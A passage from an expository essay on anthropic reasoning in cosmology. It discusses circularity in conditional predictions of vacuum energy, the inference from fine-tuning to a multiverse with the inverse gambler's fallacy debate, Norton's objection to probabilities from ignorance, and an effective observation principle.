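Weinberg replies that the result is a conditional probability, giving the vacuum energy to expect for observers whose other constants and early density variations are the same as ours. This is not circular. Someone who guesses a stranger's height from his shoe size uses a fact about the stranger, but the guess can still be wrong. However, as the calculations with a varying Q showed, a conditional prediction does not explain the values it takes as given.

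Conditioning becomes circular when the given facts already contain the answer. If a physicist takes it as given that space is flat and that matter makes up 30% of the total density, vacuum energy must make up the other 70% (ignoring the tiny contribution of radiation). This "prediction" would be correct whatever conditions observers need to exist. Maor and colleagues generalize the point to a universe with n unknown constants. Each independent measurement taken as given narrows the possibilities, and after n perfect measurements the observed values have a probability of 1. As an extreme case, they condition on the existence of their own paper, which discusses the measured vacuum energy. This makes the measured value almost certain but doesn't show how common it is across universes.

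One way to test for circularity is to ask whether physicists could determine each input without knowing the local vacuum energy. They cannot quite do this for the density variations, so Martel and colleagues had to repeat their calculation for many assumed values of the local vacuum energy. The rules for star formation raise a different problem, since they may not hold in universes unlike ours. This could make the prediction wrong, but it does not guarantee that the prediction will agree with observation.

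The link between stars and life is the weakest input. Our existence shows that the probability of life is not zero at one combination of constants but, as Maor and colleagues point out, it does not show how large that probability is or which other combinations allow life. Counting stars avoids part of the problem, but only by assuming that a star is equally likely to have observers in every region. Calling the result conditional does not make this assumption more likely to be true.

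### Choosing assumptions to fit

These calculations involve many choices. As earlier sections showed, raising the minimum mass of a galaxy with observers or changing the prior can make our vacuum energy look many times more probable. A physicist who makes such a change because the first answer looks bad, and then presents the improved agreement as a success, has used the measured value both to choose the assumptions and to test them.

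Dàvila suspects that Weinberg's flat prior is partly an illusion of scale. On a chart that runs from atoms to galaxies, all living things look about the same size, although whales are far larger than bacteria. In the same way, a prior might look flat on the scale of the full range of vacuum energies but vary a great deal within the anthropic range. This objection misses part of Weinberg's argument, which concerns the fractional change in the prior. For a smooth prior, that change is negligible however closely we look. The objection does apply to priors that are not smooth, such as the staggered ones that some string-theory models produce.

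Dàvila's criticism of the reference class is stronger. The choice of class shapes the distribution. If the class includes only observers who measure our vacuum energy, the prediction is certain to succeed. Garriga and Vilenkin avoid this by including observers who measured other values, so the calculation no longer assumes the known answer. But they still have to decide which other facts about us to condition on. Conditioning on our living in a large galaxy, for example, has much the same effect as raising the minimum galaxy mass.

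Sandora's prior for particle masses is a milder case. He chose a prior flat in the logarithm of the mass, partly because the measured masses fit it, and then used it to judge whether the masses of the electron and the two lightest quarks are typical. This would be circular if those three masses were the evidence for the prior, but not if the evidence came from the six heavier particles of the same kinds (the muon, the tau and the other four quarks), provided that the existence of observers does not depend on those six masses. Physicists could check this by basing the prior on the heavier six alone.

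To rule out such adjustments, researchers would have to write down all their choices before comparing the result with the measurement. These include the prior, its range (including whether negative values count), the set of constants that vary, the proxy, the reference class and the rule for counting observers in an infinite universe. Researchers would also have to state what result would make them abandon the prediction, as Martel and colleagues did.

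Researchers now know the value of the vacuum energy when they choose their assumptions about it, but they can still base those choices on separate evidence. For instance, they can set the minimum galaxy mass from observations of which small galaxies keep their heavy elements. They can also commit to using the same proxy and reference class for other constants. A choice made only to fit the vacuum energy would have no special reason to work for neutrino masses or dark matter.

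### Inferring an ensemble from fine-tuning

A universe is fine-tuned for a major feature, such as stable atomic nuclei or life, if it would lack that feature with slightly different constants. Some physicists and philosophers argue that fine-tuning for life is evidence for an ensemble of universes, because an ensemble makes it likely that at least one universe can support life. They then use the ensemble to explain why we see a universe that supports life.

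There is nothing wrong with inferring a hypothesis from a fact that it explains. A hiker who sees hoofprints in the snow infers that a deer has passed, and the deer explains the hoofprints. She would be wrong only to then count the same hoofprints as a successful prediction. Likewise, someone who accepts a multiverse because the vacuum energy is small enough for galaxies cannot count that fact again as a success. The value's position within the anthropic range is still a fair test, because the inference did not use it. Weinberg's calculation takes the multiverse from theories of inflation and quantum gravity rather than inferring it from fine-tuning.

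The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a different objection in 1987. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. He is wrong because this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six regardless of how many came before it. Hacking called the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy and accused some multiverse arguments of making it.

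Three philosophers independently replied that his example leaves out the selection effect. Suppose the gambler has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. The chance that he will be called in is about 3% if there is only one roll and 94% if there are up to 100. Being called in therefore favours up to 100 rolls over a single roll by about 34 to 1. We resemble this gambler, because we could not have observed a universe without life.

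Roger White and Phil Dowe developed Hacking's objection. They argued that we know that *this* universe supports life, not only that *some* universe does. If each universe gets its constants independently, other universes do not make this one more likely to support life.

Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, replies that White treats our universe differently from the others without a good reason. On White's view, once we know that some universe supports life, learning that it is ours makes a multiverse less likely, while learning that it is a different one would make a multiverse more likely. White's supporters might justify the difference by pointing out that if we assume from the start that our universe exists, finding life in a different one proves there are at least two.

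The dispute therefore depends on how we pick out "this universe". The gambler in the room can point to the roll before he sees the result, but nobody could point to our universe before it had observers. Bostrom compares us to an angel whose messenger looks for a universe with observers and reports the one he finds. The report supports any theory that makes at least one such universe likely. It does not favour a theory with a million such universes over one with ten, because the messenger would have found one either way. (Someone who accepts SIA would disagree and favour the million.) Bostrom's analogy seems the better account of our evidence, although it supports a weaker conclusion than many defenders of the multiverse want.

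The conclusion of a Bayesian calculation can also be built into its prior. Coleman (2012), in *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis*, compares a universe that has the same life-permitting constants everywhere with an ensemble in which the constants vary. In both cases, all observers find themselves somewhere that supports life, so this observation cannot distinguish between them. Coleman still favours the ensemble by a factor of 1/F, where F is the chance that randomly chosen constants permit observers. This factor comes entirely from his prior, which multiplies the probability of the uniform universe by F.

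A clearer version starts with a 50% probability for an ensemble and 50% for a single universe with unknown constants. The probability that observers exist is then F in the single universe and close to 1 in a large ensemble, so their existence favours the ensemble by a factor of about 1/F. This version uses evidence, but it still depends on the initial 50% and the value of F, and it compares only two possibilities. Roush points out that physicists would want to explain why stable nuclei depend so delicately on particle masses even if they had no interest in life, and a deeper law might explain this. In that case, fine-tuning would be a sign that current theories are incomplete, and we would not need an ensemble to explain it.

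### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton's 2010 objection goes further, because he denies that ignorance gives us a probability such as F at all. Suppose one of three possibilities, A, B and C, is true, and we have no evidence about which. A probability distribution that treats them alike gives each of them 1/3, so "A or B" gets 2/3 and counts as twice as well supported as C. Norton argues that if our evidence is completely neutral, it should support "A or B" exactly as much as it supports A alone. No probability distribution can do this, because the probability of "A or B" has to be the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

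If he is right, the inference from fine-tuning to an ensemble fails when F only expresses ignorance about where a single universe's constants came from. Dàvila raises a similar worry about the number of observers. Not knowing how many exist does not by itself justify weighting universes by their populations. That requires a separate principle, such as typicality.

A Bayesian can partly accommodate Norton by using a set of distributions instead of one, as *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* proposes. In the simple example with α between 0 and 1,000, a set that contains the prior flat in ρ and the prior flat in E gives a range of 0.1% to 18% for the chance that α ≤ 1. This range reflects how little we know, but it is too wide for a useful test.

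Norton's objection has much less force when the distribution comes from physics. The uniform prior for the axion's starting angle is derived from a model of how the angle varies between regions, so it represents more than ignorance. Weinberg's flat prior is an intermediate case. It follows from assuming that the true distribution is smooth near zero, but nobody has derived that distribution.

### Replacing observers with an observational situation

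Azhar and Linnemann think much of the trouble comes from the word "observers". Physicists work with effective theories, which apply only over a limited range of energies or distances. The standard theory of cosmology has variables for the density of matter but none for people, so it cannot be used to work out what observers need. Azhar and Linnemann propose an "effective observation principle", which replaces observers with some condition δ that the theory can describe. This could be the presence of carbon nuclei, heavy elements or a certain pattern of early density variations. What δ requires then limits what we can expect to observe. They recommend describing our situation as specifically as the theory allows.

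One of their examples is the strength of electromagnetism, which pushes the protons in a nucleus apart. In a simple model where the strong force stays the same, a nucleus with Z protons and a total of A protons and neutrons will not split as long as electromagnetism is less than 49A/Z² times its strength in our universe. Requiring stable carbon (Z = 6, A = 12) limits electromagnetism to about 16 times its actual strength. Requiring stable oxygen lowers the limit to about 12 times, and requiring stable sulphur lowers it to about 6.

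The principle deals well with the complaint that the argument doesn't need life, since under the principle carbon is enough for this argument. It also helps with the problem of old evidence. In Earman's calculation, the probability of life given a cosmological theory is hard to define because the theory does not mention life. The probability of δ is at least meaningful, though physicists may not know how to calculate it.

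It does less about inputs from our own universe, since Azhar and Linnemann acknowledge that we choose δ by considering what matters to beings somewhat like us. They also doubt that any fixed procedure could select the best δ, so people can still choose assumptions to fit. Their advice to be specific even carries the risk that a limit will be close to the measured value mainly because the description of our situation includes more of the physics of our own universe. For example, the same formula applied to uranium-238 (Z = 92) gives a limit of only 1.4, and someone could defend including uranium on the ground that radioactive nuclei help to maintain the Earth's magnetic field, which protects the atmosphere.

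Azhar and Linnemann avoid the complaint about inferring an ensemble because they use the principle only as a warning about selection effects, not as an explanation of the constants. Used this way, the principle does not provide a probability distribution. Sudoh and colleagues had already taken a similar approach when they counted stars instead of observers. To turn their share of stars into a probability for our own measurement, they still needed a prior and the assumption that we are typical.
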